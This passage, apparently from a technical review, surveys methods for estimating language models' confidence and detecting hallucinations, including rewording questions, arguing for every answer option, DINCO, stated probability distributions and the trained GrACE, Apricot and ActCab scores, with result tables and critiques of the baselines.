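Rewording open questions also costs more than sampling answers to the original question, because the model has to write the new versions. With ChatGPT, rewording cost 0.4 cents per question, compared with 0.2 cents for ten samples. Changing names or the order of options adds almost nothing to the cost.

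### Rewording or resampling?

*SAC3* (2023) also rewords the question and discards versions that change its meaning, and *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses agreement across five wordings as a confidence score. It is less clear whether rewording works better than repeating the same question.

In *Think Twice Before Trusting*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the entropy of a model's answers to reworded questions as a baseline for their own method, which has the model argue for each possible answer. With GPT-3.5, the entropy baseline had a lower AUROC than self-consistency on five of six datasets, though the gap was under 0.01 on two of those. The baseline averaged 0.65 and self-consistency averaged 0.68.

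Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, found a larger benefit. They tested Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models on three multiple-choice tests. For each question, they took the most common answer across ten rewordings and used its share of the answers as the confidence. This share had a higher AUROC than the answer's token probability for every model on every test. For Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, the AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.74 for token probability.

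But accuracy fell in eight of the nine pairings, including from 74% to 60% for Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge. Some rewordings probably spoiled the question, causing errors that are easy to spot because the answers vary between rewordings. The token probability had the better Brier score in seven of the nine pairings, even though Yang and colleagues had chosen the rewording style with the best Brier score for each pairing.

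### What disagreement says about knowledge

Zhao and colleagues assume that a model whose answers change with the wording lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* They took factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had got wrong and tried ten rewordings of each, with different instructions and decoding settings. The models got 62% of these questions right at least once, so for those questions they could produce the right answer, but the original wording didn't elicit it.

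With 30 rewordings, the median share of right answers on these questions was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, so a majority vote would usually still be wrong. Rewording is therefore better at flagging possible errors than at finding the correct answer. Some right answers may also have been lucky guesses, which become more likely with more attempts.

The models answered another 36% of the questions wrong under every condition, without expressing doubt. They repeated the same wrong answer every time on at most that share of questions, because a model can also give several different wrong answers, which entropy would detect.

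When one of the instructions allowed the models to say "I don't know", the share of persistent, confident errors fell from 36% to 4%. In most of the other cases, the model admitted uncertainty under at least one condition. Allowing this answer takes much less effort than rewording the questions. But detectors that rely on uncertainty missed half of the errors in that 4%, compared with about a third of the errors that some rewording could correct.

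### Consistently wrong answers

The main objection to self-detection is that, like self-consistency, it misses errors that the model repeats every time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this. In an example from *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025), a model asked for "a third divided by a half" calculated 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 in sample after sample, so the semantic entropy was 0 even though the right answer is two-thirds.

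Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They found that the number of such errors stays about the same or rises as models get larger. Semantic entropy, P(True), token probabilities and probes (small classifiers that read the hidden states) all had trouble detecting them. If larger models mainly avoid the errors on which answers vary, agreement between answers will become less useful for finding the remaining errors.

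Common misconceptions are one source of consistent errors. On TruthfulQA, which tests for such misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found confident errors even on questions where the model had the relevant knowledge, so missing knowledge is not the only cause.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model's answer is wrong when most of its samples agree. Students in a graduate course had GPT-4.1 answer hard science questions from GPQA Diamond 50 times each, without telling it to reason first. At least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The error rate over all cases was 52%, so answers with high agreement were only slightly more likely to be correct. GPT-4.1 mini, when told to reason step by step, had an error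 rate of 28% at the same level of agreement.

The students wrote their own prompts, so some of these errors also persisted when the instructions changed. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried the question, although only two or three students tried a typical question. Ding notes that the answer key may be wrong for a few questions.

Rewording can expose some errors that repeated sampling misses. The model that answered 6 had read "a third" as 3, and it might well have answered correctly if given "1/3 ÷ 1/2". Ding also changed the order of the answer options on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content across the orders on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Much of the agreement within one order therefore reflected the position of the options, which Zhao and colleagues' reordering would reveal.

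A second model may help find the errors that remain. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors recurred in another. But Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 questions, about twice the rate expected by chance, so agreement between two models is not independent confirmation of an answer. The two figures measure different things, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had just three wrong options.

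### Asking the model to spot false statements

In a simpler form of self-detection, the model judges whether a given statement is false. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (November 2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, mostly with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model paraphrased 26,803 factual sentences and made a false version of each by changing one key phrase, such as "Scotland" to "Ireland". It then judged every sentence, either directly or after reasoning step by step.

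GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of the false sentences when it judged them directly and 58.2% when it used step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same results, and Llama 3.1 70B improved from 52.4% to 68.5% with reasoning.

Part of the gain came from the model becoming more likely to call any sentence false. The reported precision implies that the share of true sentences GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly called false rose from about 4% to 11%. Reasoning still helped overall, raising accuracy from 59.0% to 73.5% on a test where guessing would give 50%.

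The model wrote the false sentences on request, so they were not natural errors. A model may know that "Scotland" is right when it changes it to "Ireland" on purpose, but may not know this when it writes "Ireland" by mistake. As a check, Kadotani and colleagues hid the changed phrase and had the model fill the gap. It chose the same false phrase 3.17% of the time, against 0.775% by chance. They take this as evidence that the sentences resemble real hallucinations, but it also means that the model would rarely have made these mistakes without being asked to. The detection rate for natural errors could be quite different.

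Detection also depended on the subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo detected more than 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies, but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. It did better on subjects with more Wikipedia page views. Zhao and colleagues had found that the questions ChatGPT got wrong tended to be about less popular subjects, judging by the number of search results, so the self-check is weakest on the subjects where errors are most likely.

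## Does arguing for every possible answer reduce overconfidence?

Rewording a question can produce different answers, but like self-consistency and P(True), it judges only answers that the model generated, and models tend to be overconfident in those. Li and colleagues see this as a weakness of most self-detection methods, because nothing lowers the model's confidence in a wrong answer if it never evaluates the alternatives. They therefore have the model argue for every possible answer before it states its confidence.

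They first tried the idea without any arguments, using pairs of texts such as a film review and a copy that people had edited just enough to reverse its verdict. The two texts have different correct labels, so if GPT-3.5 gives both the same label, at least one answer is wrong. In that case, the researchers replaced the confidence $c$ in the original answer with

$$c' = \frac{1}{2}\Bigl(c + \frac{1-\bar{c}}{k-1}\Bigr)$$

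where $\bar{c}$ is the confidence in the answer for the edited copy and $k$ is the number of possible labels. If the model calls both reviews positive, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the new confidence is (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55. If the labels differed, they simply averaged the two confidences. This raised the AUROC, mostly by lowering the scores of wrong answers. But few datasets come with edited copies, so the researchers needed another way to bring in the alternatives.

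### The method and an example

The full method starts from an answer that the model has already given to a question with $N$ possible answers:

1. In a separate prompt for each possible answer, have the model explain why that answer is the right one.
2. Put all the explanations into a Top-K prompt, which asks for the possible answers with a probability for each.
3. Repeat step 2 with the explanations in reverse order.
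4. Average the two probabilities stated for the original answer.

One of the paper's examples asks how to repair a torn shirt. Option (a) is to thread a needle, pull the torn fabric together and sew. Option (b) is the same, except that you turn the shirt inside out first. GPT-3.5 chose (a), which is wrong, and stated a confidence of 0.7 when given a plain Top-K prompt.

The model then argued for (a) on the grounds that the instructions are clear and have no unnecessary steps, and for (b) on the grounds that turning the shirt inside out hides the stitches. It gave (a) a probability of 0.6 when the argument for (a) came first and 0.3 when the argument for (b) came first. The final confidence in (a) is the average, 0.45.

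In both prompts, the model preferred the answer whose argument came first. In the paper's other example, about removing dog hair from a couch, each option got 0.7 when its argument came first and 0.3 when it came second, so the wrong answer averaged 0.5, down from 0.7. The lower score is appropriate, but it came from averaging out the effect of order, not from the arguments favouring the right answer.

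For a question with $N$ options, the method calls the model $N + 2$ times, which is 4 calls for two options and 7 for five. Li and colleagues used 30 calls for self-consistency. Comparing the number of calls overstates how much computation the method saves, because each argument can run to 200 tokens and both final prompts contain all the arguments, while a self-consistency sample can be a single word or letter.

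### Results on GPT-3.5

The main tests, from 2024, used 300 questions from each of six datasets. IMDB and Flipkart contain film and product reviews to label as positive or negative. SNLI and HANS test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and CommonsenseQA and PIQA test everyday knowledge. The table also includes CAPE, which uses no arguments and averages results over five versions of the Top-K prompt with different layouts and option orders.

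| Test | AUROC: plain Top-K | Arguments, one order | Arguments, both orders | CAPE | ECE: plain Top-K | Arguments, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.828 | 0.759 | 0.879 | 0.877 | 0.242 | 0.045 |
| Flipkart | 0.793 | 0.717 | 0.813 | 0.764 | 0.131 | 0.015 |
| SNLI | 0.636 | 0.706 | 0.779 | 0.690 | 0.089 | 0.157 |
| HANS | 0.533 | 0.607 | 0.699 | 0.719 | 0.273 | 0.022 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.694 | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.787 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
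| PIQA | 0.768 | 0.804 | 0.834 | 0.879 | 0.060 | 0.016 |

The full method beat the plain Top-K prompt on AUROC in all six tests, by 0.098 on average, and lowered the ECE in five. On SNLI the ECE rose from 0.089 to 0.157, probably because the scores became too low. To classify answers as right or wrong from their scores, the researchers used a threshold of 0.25 for SNLI and 0.5 for the other datasets. Combining the method's score with the plain Top-K score lowered the ECE on SNLI to 0.024.

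Adding the second order produced about 70% of the average gain in AUROC. With only one order, the arguments lowered AUROC below the plain prompt's on both sets of reviews. But on CommonsenseQA, nearly all the gain came from the arguments.

CAPE, which uses no arguments, achieved about four fifths of the average gain and did better than the full method on HANS and PIQA. A good part of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging over several versions of the prompt. Li and colleagues did not test a plain Top-K prompt with the options in two orders, which would have been a useful control. Combining arguments with several prompt layouts gave the best AUROC on HANS (0.745) and PIQA (0.903).

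Two other ablations support the use of arguments for different answers. Replacing the arguments with ordinary chains of reasoning from the question gave an average AUROC of 0.716, hardly above the plain prompt's 0.709. Such chains often lead to the same answer, so the prompt may contain no case for the alternatives. Presenting the arguments one at a time and averaging the resulting confidences gave an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.807 when the model received them all together.

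Some of these differences are uncertain. GPT-3.5 got 95% of the IMDB questions right, so the AUROC there depends on about 15 wrong answers. The wording of the prompt that requests the arguments also matters. On HANS, the AUROC was 0.699 with the original prompt but averaged 0.627 with reworded ones.

Arguments on both sides may help people too. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates judged AI answers to hard science problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Among people who saw only the answer, 47.3% of the answers they accepted were wrong. The share was 43.9% for those who also saw an argument for the answer, and 40.9% for those who saw arguments for and against it. But each group had only 25 people, so the difference between the last two groups could easily be chance.

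### Where the method fails

Open questions don't come with a list of possible answers to argue for, so to test the method on TruthfulQA without options, Li and colleagues used one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GLM-4 as the candidates. The AUROC was 0.623, compared with 0.618 for the plain Top-K prompt. Two candidates may not be enough, because both models can repeat the same misconception, leaving no argument for the correct answer.

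The method also requires the model to argue for answers other than its own prediction. Gemini 1.0 Pro often explained its own prediction instead of the answer it was assigned. Its AUROC fell from 0.840 with the plain prompt to 0.820 with the arguments on Flipkart, but rose on the other two datasets tested. Newer models follow instructions much better, so this failure may have become rare.

A more lasting problem is that the arguments helped less when the model had already reasoned its way to an answer. On CommonsenseQA, the researchers applied the method to the most common answer from 30 chains of reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.750, about the same as the 0.743 from agreement among the chains. With GLM-4 on the same dataset, the method scored 0.725, about the same as the plain Top-K prompt (0.723) and well below agreement among chains of reasoning (0.831).

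### The token-probability baseline

Li and colleagues also compared their method with the average token probability of GPT-3.5's answer, which had an AUROC of 0.324 on Flipkart, 0.560 on HANS and 0.433 on CommonsenseQA. They conclude that average token probability is of limited use for large models that follow instructions well.

But the Flipkart result is well below chance. When a wrong answer was compared with a right one, the wrong answer had the higher average probability about two times in three, so reversing the ranking would have given an AUROC of 0.676. With about 45 wrong answers, the Flipkart result is too far from 0.5 to be luck, though the other two results could be. Something other than doubt about the answer, such as extra words in the reply, was probably affecting the average.

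The probability of the answer alone can be much more informative. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, using only the probability each model gave to the letter it chose. GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average AUROC of 0.757 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.855. The probabilities were usually too high. More accurate models were not better calibrated, but their probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

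Those datasets differ from the ones Li and colleagues used, so the answer letter's probability might still have performed worse than arguing for each answer. Their baseline shows that averaging token probabilities can fail badly, but it is only weak evidence that GPT-3.5's token probabilities contained no useful signal.

### Is it enough to see the alternatives?

If models are overconfident because they overlook other answers, just listing those answers might help. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked six models the SimpleQA questions, first without options and then with the right answer listed alongside three plausible wrong ones. GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.450 to 0.037.

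Most of that improvement came from accuracy, which rose from 35% to 73% because choosing an answer is easier than recalling one. Seeing the answer options did little to lower the models' confidence. Adding ECE to accuracy gives a rough average confidence of 0.80 without options and 0.77 with them. GPT-4o mini's confidence fell by a similar amount, from about 0.83 to 0.79, but its accuracy with options was only 47%, so it was still badly overconfident.

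### Dividing by the confidence in invented alternatives

Li and colleagues attribute overconfidence to a model's bias towards its own answers. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models' confidence in the options in a user's message added up to well over 100%, which suggests that models are also overconfident in answers supplied by the user.

A model that has learned little about a topic may assign higher confidence to a claim simply because the claim is in the prompt. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) call this suggestibility in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. For instance, a model that has never learned when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born might give 60% confidence to "1980" and, when asked separately, 60% to "1990".

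In a test of this, Qwen3-8B rated ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, one at a time. Its total confidence across the ten answers tended to be higher on questions it got wrong, as predicted.

Their method, DINCO, assumes that suggestibility multiplies the confidence in all competing answers to a question by about the same factor. The true confidences in a complete set of competing answers should add up to 1, so the inflated ones should add up to that factor. Dividing by the total then removes the inflation. For an answer $c_0$ with confidence $f(c_0)$, the corrected confidence is

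$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} w_c\, f(c)\bigr)}$$

The sum runs over alternatives that the model generates itself. The weight $w_c$ comes from a small language model that checks whether two statements contradict each other. The weight is close to 0 for an alternative compatible with the original answer, and it is reduced for alternatives that repeat one another. The maximum prevents the correction from raising a confidence when the total is below 1.

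Suppose the model gives 0.6 to "1980", 0.6 to "1990" and 0.3 to "1985", and all the weights are 1. Dividing by the total of 1.5 lowers the confidence in "1980" to 0.4. DINCO then averages this with self-consistency. If one of five sampled answers is "1980", its self-consistency is 0.2 and the final score is (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin's main tests use P(True), which they count as verbalised confidence. The table also shows a version of DINCO that uses stated confidence numbers, so it needs only the model's text output. DINCO used five alternatives and five samples, while self-consistency used ten samples.

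| Confidence score | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| P(True), divided by the total | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 | 0.105 | 0.662 |
| Self-consistency | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.149 | 0.819 | 0.263 | 0.800 | 0.098 | 0.773 |
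| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |
| DINCO, text only | – | – | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |

Dividing by the total improved both calibration and ranking for all three models, so it did more than lower every score. Adding self-consistency improved both further. On TriviaQA, self-consistency with 100 samples did not match DINCO, although it took 7.6 times as much computation. DINCO also gave the two answers different scores in 99.8% of pairs, compared with 67% for P(True), which makes it easier to choose a precise threshold.

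The results are weaker for models that provide only text. The text-only version of DINCO was better calibrated than self-consistency but worse at ranking answers, especially for GPT-4.1. When token probabilities were available, the plain probability of the answer ranked SimpleQA answers slightly better than DINCO did. DINCO has the advantage of also working on long answers. On individual claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies, its ECE was 0.076, compared with 0.433 for P(True).

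Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that the model should rate each alternative in a separate prompt, because a model that sees them together, as in Li and colleagues' method, can use arithmetic to make the numbers add up to 1. This hides the inconsistency that DINCO measures. Their results support this only in part. When both methods used stated numbers, dividing separate ratings by their total gave GPT-4.1 a better ECE than the Top-K prompt (0.213 against 0.338) but a slightly worse AUROC (0.607 against 0.632).

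### Stating a whole distribution

An approach that uses less compute puts all the answers in one prompt. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) have the model reason about all plausible answers and give them probabilities that add up to 1. For open questions, the model can assign part of the total to "None of the above". The answer with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

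They compared this with asking for a single confidence number and with a Top-K prompt that asks for two guesses. The multiple-choice results are averages over two medical exams and MMLU-Pro. The open questions come from a set of medical cases to diagnose and from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

| Model and questions | ECE: one number | Top-2 | Distribution | AUROC: one number | Top-2 | Distribution |
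|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 | 0.658 | 0.655 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-4B, open | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 | 0.645 | 0.640 | 0.681 |
| DeepSeek-V3, multiple choice | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 | 0.689 | 0.707 | 0.733 |
| DeepSeek-V3, open | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 | 0.712 | 0.671 | 0.731 |
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 | 0.648 | 0.734 | 0.760 |
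| GPT-4.1, open | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 | 0.679 | 0.705 | 0.718 |

The distribution did best in every row on both measures, and accuracy barely changed. Calibration improved much more than ranking, particularly for Qwen3-4B. Its ECE on multiple-choice questions fell by more than half, but its AUROC rose by only 0.012.

Much of the benefit on multiple-choice questions comes from making the confidence scores add up to 1, which software can also do. Without this requirement, GPT-4.1's ECE on these questions rose to 0.223 and its AUROC fell to 0.680. When software divided each of these scores by their total, the ECE was 0.109 and the AUROC 0.750, about as good as when the model made the scores add up to 1 itself. On open questions, the model's own distribution was clearly better, as rescaling with software gave an AUROC of only 0.674.

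A model can give a confidence for each of several answers and still assign those confidences poorly. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give several answers with a confidence for each. In one of their examples, the model ranks tuberculosis first, pneumonia second and bronchitis third, with confidences of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. These add up to 1, but pneumonia and bronchitis get the same confidence despite their different ranks, and nothing is left for any other disease. The model's first diagnosis was also right less often on the medical dataset, 43% of the time compared with 55% for a model trained to give one answer with a confidence.

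The approach also works poorly where the model can't easily think of alternatives. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, asking Qwen3-4B for a distribution instead of a single number raised the ECE from 0.239 to 0.305, lowered the AUROC from 0.741 to 0.653, and reduced accuracy from 73% to 67%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a mathematical derivation usually leads to one result, so the model has no real alternatives to compare it with. Training with a reward for calibration largely removed the problem.

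Evidence from the newest models is less direct. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 estimated how likely a statement was, given a short description of a scene. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of answers at exactly 0% or 100% by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points in all 15 configurations tested. The statements have no known correct probability, so the study can't show whether the less extreme answers were better calibrated.

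## How does GrACE turn a special token into a confidence score?

A prompt can make a model consider other answers, but the model still writes its confidence as text. *GrACE*, a 2026 paper by Zhang, Liu and Patras, describes a way to train a model to express confidence through a new token that has no other use. (The method is unrelated to GRACE, a benchmark that compares models' calibration with people's, and to GRACE, which trains models to answer from supplied evidence or decline.)

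In the paper's opening illustration, a user asks which band Chris Martin sings for, and the model answers "AC/DC". When the user also asks for its confidence as a percentage, the model states 95%. GrACE gives the same wrong answer a confidence of 0.19.

Software computes the 0.19 from the model's logits, and the model never writes the number. GrACE is therefore a readout and a form of token confidence. Its score differs from the probability of the answer's own tokens because training makes it an estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

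### From hidden state to score

The researchers add one token to the model's vocabulary, here called the confidence token, and place it after the answer. Like every other token, it has an embedding, a vector that represents it inside the model. The model computes a token's logit by multiplying the current hidden state $z$ with that token's vector $w$. The confidence is the softmax probability of the confidence token:

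$$c = \frac{\exp(w_{\text{conf}} \cdot z)}{\sum_{v} \exp(w_v \cdot z)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The researchers describe this as the similarity between the hidden state and the token's embedding. But the score also depends on every other token's logit, which is clearer in an equivalent form:

$$c = \sigma\Bigl(\ell_{\text{conf}} - \log \sum_{v \neq \text{conf}} e^{\ell_v}\Bigr)$$

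GrACE works like P(True), except that it compares the confidence token with all other tokens together, instead of comparing "True" with "False". If the confidence token's logit is 4.0, its exponential is 54.6. If the exponentials of all the other logits add up to 29.4, the confidence is 54.6 / 84.0 = 0.65. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* describes a related readout that compares only two reserved tokens.

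The paper does not make entirely clear which position the hidden state comes from. It defines $z$ as the last layer's hidden state at the confidence token itself, and the researchers describe an additional pass in which the model can reflect on its answer. Taken literally, this means the software adds the token, the model processes it, and the score is the probability that the same token would come next again. But according to the ACL version, training also makes the model consistently produce the token at the end of its response. That fits reading the hidden state one position earlier, at the end of the answer, where the score would be the probability of writing the token for the first time.

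On the second reading, a model trained to give the token a probability of 0.1 after a doubtful answer would usually write something else there, so the software would have to get the probability without waiting for the token to appear. The definition favours the first reading, but anyone reimplementing the method should check the published code. On either reading, the score comes from just after the answer, close to where Kumaran and colleagues found a stored confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B.

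### Where the training targets come from

To train the score, the researchers need a target confidence for each answer. They know only whether each answer was right or wrong, so they group similar answers and use the accuracy of each group:

1. Have the model answer 2,000 training questions, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. For each question and answer, average the last layer's hidden states over all the tokens.
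3. Split the examples into $k$ parts. Train a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the averaged hidden state, to predict the marks on all parts but one. Use it to score the part left out, and repeat until every answer has a score.
4. Sort the answers into bins of equal width by probe score.
5. Give every answer in a bin the same target, the share of answers in that bin that are right.

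If 200 answers fall into one bin and 130 are right, all 200 get a target of 0.65, including the 70 wrong ones. Leaving out one part at a time matters because a probe can memorise the answers it was trained on, and its scores for those would be too good.

In 2022, Lin and colleagues similarly labelled each GPT-3 answer with the model's accuracy on that type of arithmetic problem. GrACE instead groups answers by the model's hidden states, so a right and a wrong answer to similar questions can get different targets.

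### The training loss

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[(t_i - c_i)^2 - \gamma \log p(y_i \mid x_i)\Bigr]$$

Here $t_i$ is the target for example $i$, $c_i$ is the confidence, and $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability of the model's own answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.1.

The first term moves the confidence towards the target. If the target is 0.65 and the confidence is 0.90, this term contributes 0.0625. The second term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which discourages the model from changing its answers while it learns to rate them. An answer with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.069. Because the model trains on its own answers, right or wrong, this term doesn't teach it any new facts.

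The researchers leave the confidence token out of the second term. Otherwise that term would reward the model for giving the token a probability of 1 after every answer, which would conflict with the targets.

GrACE trains only the new token's embedding and a set of small matrices added to the model (a technique called LoRA). These make up 0.3% to 0.4% of the model's parameters. After training, the probe is no longer needed, and each answer requires about one extra token.

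### Two other trained methods

Zhang, Liu and Patras compare GrACE with two earlier methods that also learn from labelled answers.

*Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) introduces Apricot, which groups questions by their text, without using the hidden states of the language model being assessed. An embedding model turns each question into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups questions with similar vectors. The target for each answer is the assessed model's accuracy on that question's cluster. If a cluster has three questions and the model gets two right, all three answers get a target of 0.67. A small separate language model, DeBERTa, then learns to predict the target from the text of the question and answer.

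Apricot needs only text, so it works with closed models. On TriviaQA with GPT-3.5, it had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.63 for a stated percentage and 0.69 for length-normalised likelihood. The stated percentage was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.06 for Apricot. But GPT-3.5 got 85% of these questions right, so a constant confidence of 0.85 would also have had an ECE near 0.

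Ulmer and colleagues found that Apricot worked fairly well even when it saw only the question. It seems to rely partly on learning which kinds of question are hard for the model, which makes it less reliable when the questions change.

ActCab is a linear probe used directly as a confidence score. In Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding*, the score is

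$$c = \sigma\Bigl(W \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i + b\Bigr)$$

where $h_i$ is the last layer's hidden state at the answer's $i$-th token, and $W$ and $b$ are learned. GrACE borrows its binned targets from this method. The probe adds less than 0.001% to the number of parameters, and training it takes under an hour on one graphics card.

On five question sets with Llama 2 7B, ActCab had an average ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.118 for sequence likelihood and 0.125 for self-consistency. The probe can also guide which answer the model gives. At each step, Liu and colleagues used it to score the seven most likely next tokens, then chose the token with the best combination of probability and probe score. In their example, this corrects the answer to where the Pilgrims first landed from Plymouth to Provincetown.

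Using group accuracies as targets improved calibration in both the ActCab and Apricot papers. Replacing 0 and 1 labels with bin accuracies lowered ActCab's average ECE from 0.080 to 0.054. Using cluster accuracies lowered Apricot's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.14 to 0.06 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.16 to 0.09 for Vicuna-7B. In theory, 0 and 1 labels should also lead to calibrated scores, because squared error against them is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. The GrACE paper does not compare the two kinds of target, so it is unknown how much the binned targets contribute to its results.

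### Results on short factual questions

The main experiment tested Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters), Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 test questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ, asked without answer options. The baselines were length-normalised sequence likelihood, the same likelihood after Platt scaling, P(True), the model's stated percentage confidence, Apricot and ActCab. The first table gives the ECE.

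| Method | Phi-3, TriviaQA | Phi-3, SciQ | Llama 2, TriviaQA | Llama 2, SciQ | Llama 3.1, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.146 | 0.145 | 0.126 | 0.165 | 0.157 | 0.246 |
| Platt scaling | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.140 | 0.101 | 0.133 | 0.090 |
| P(True) | 0.127 | 0.318 | 0.098 | 0.075 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| Stated percentage | 0.273 | 0.365 | 0.343 | 0.561 | 0.115 | 0.211 |
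| Apricot | 0.097 | 0.071 | 0.119 | 0.084 | 0.098 | 0.171 |
| ActCab | 0.085 | 0.087 | 0.052 | 0.093 | 0.078 | 0.110 |
| GrACE | 0.076 | 0.052 | 0.084 | 0.055 | 0.059 | 0.082 |

The second table gives the AUROC. It leaves out Platt scaling, which has the same AUROC as sequence likelihood.

| Method | Phi-3, TriviaQA | Phi-3, SciQ | Llama 2, TriviaQA | Llama 2, SciQ | Llama 3.1, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1, SciQ |
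|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.733 | 0.614 | 0.794 | 0.695 |
| P(True) | 0.817 | 0.797 | 0.660 | 0.494 | 0.537 | 0.528 |
| Stated percentage | 0.630 | 0.564 | 0.509 | 0.531 | 0.700 | 0.641 |
| Apricot | 0.784 | 0.765 | 0.816 | 0.820 | 0.744 | 0.699 |
| ActCab | 0.643 | 0.702 | 0.562 | 0.600 | 0.727 | 0.691 |
| GrACE | 0.819 | 0.824 | 0.842 | 0.877 | 0.810 | 0.756 |

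GrACE had the best AUROC in all six settings and the best ECE in five. Averaged over the six, it improved on Apricot by 3.9 percentage points in ECE, 2.5 in Brier score and 5.0 in AUROC. The paper's introduction gives smaller gains of 2.6, 1.8 and 4.4, which don't match its table. The training changed accuracy by less than one point in every setting.

GrACE's advantage varies a lot. For Phi-3 on TriviaQA, its AUROC was only 0.004 higher than that of sequence likelihood, which needs no training. For Llama 2 on SciQ, the gap was 0.263.

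ActCab had the lower ECE for Llama 2 on TriviaQA, but it gave most answers a confidence near 0.5. Llama 2 got 59.9% of the questions right, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.599 would have produced a Brier score of 0.240, almost the same as ActCab's 0.238. ActCab's result is therefore close to the degenerate case of rescaled Model A.

The stated percentage did worst overall, but not in every comparison. For Llama 3.1 on TriviaQA, it was better calibrated than sequence likelihood (ECE of 0.115 against 0.157) but worse at separating correct from incorrect answers (AUROC of 0.700 against 0.794). The same pattern appeared on SciQ.

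The table's ECE of 0.561 for Llama 2's stated percentages on SciQ is probably an error. Llama 2 got 57.2% of the questions right, so its ECE would have been 0.428 if it had stated 100% every time, and the researchers describe most of the stated percentages as above 90%.

### Were the baselines strong enough?

Some of the baselines look weaker than they should be. Platt scaling had a Brier score of 0.224 for Phi-3 on TriviaQA and 0.246 on SciQ. Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to Phi-3's accuracy, would have scored 0.229 and 0.243. The raw likelihoods ranked TriviaQA answers well, with an AUROC of 0.815, so a properly fitted curve should have done much better than a constant. The curve was probably too flat, which would make GrACE's lead over rescaled likelihoods look larger than it is.

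The ActCab results are also puzzling, because GrACE takes its targets from the same kind of probe. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, ActCab had an AUROC of 0.562. If a probe barely separates right answers from wrong ones, the accuracy in every bin, and therefore every target, should be close to the overall 60%. Yet the reported targets were spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, with peaks near both ends.

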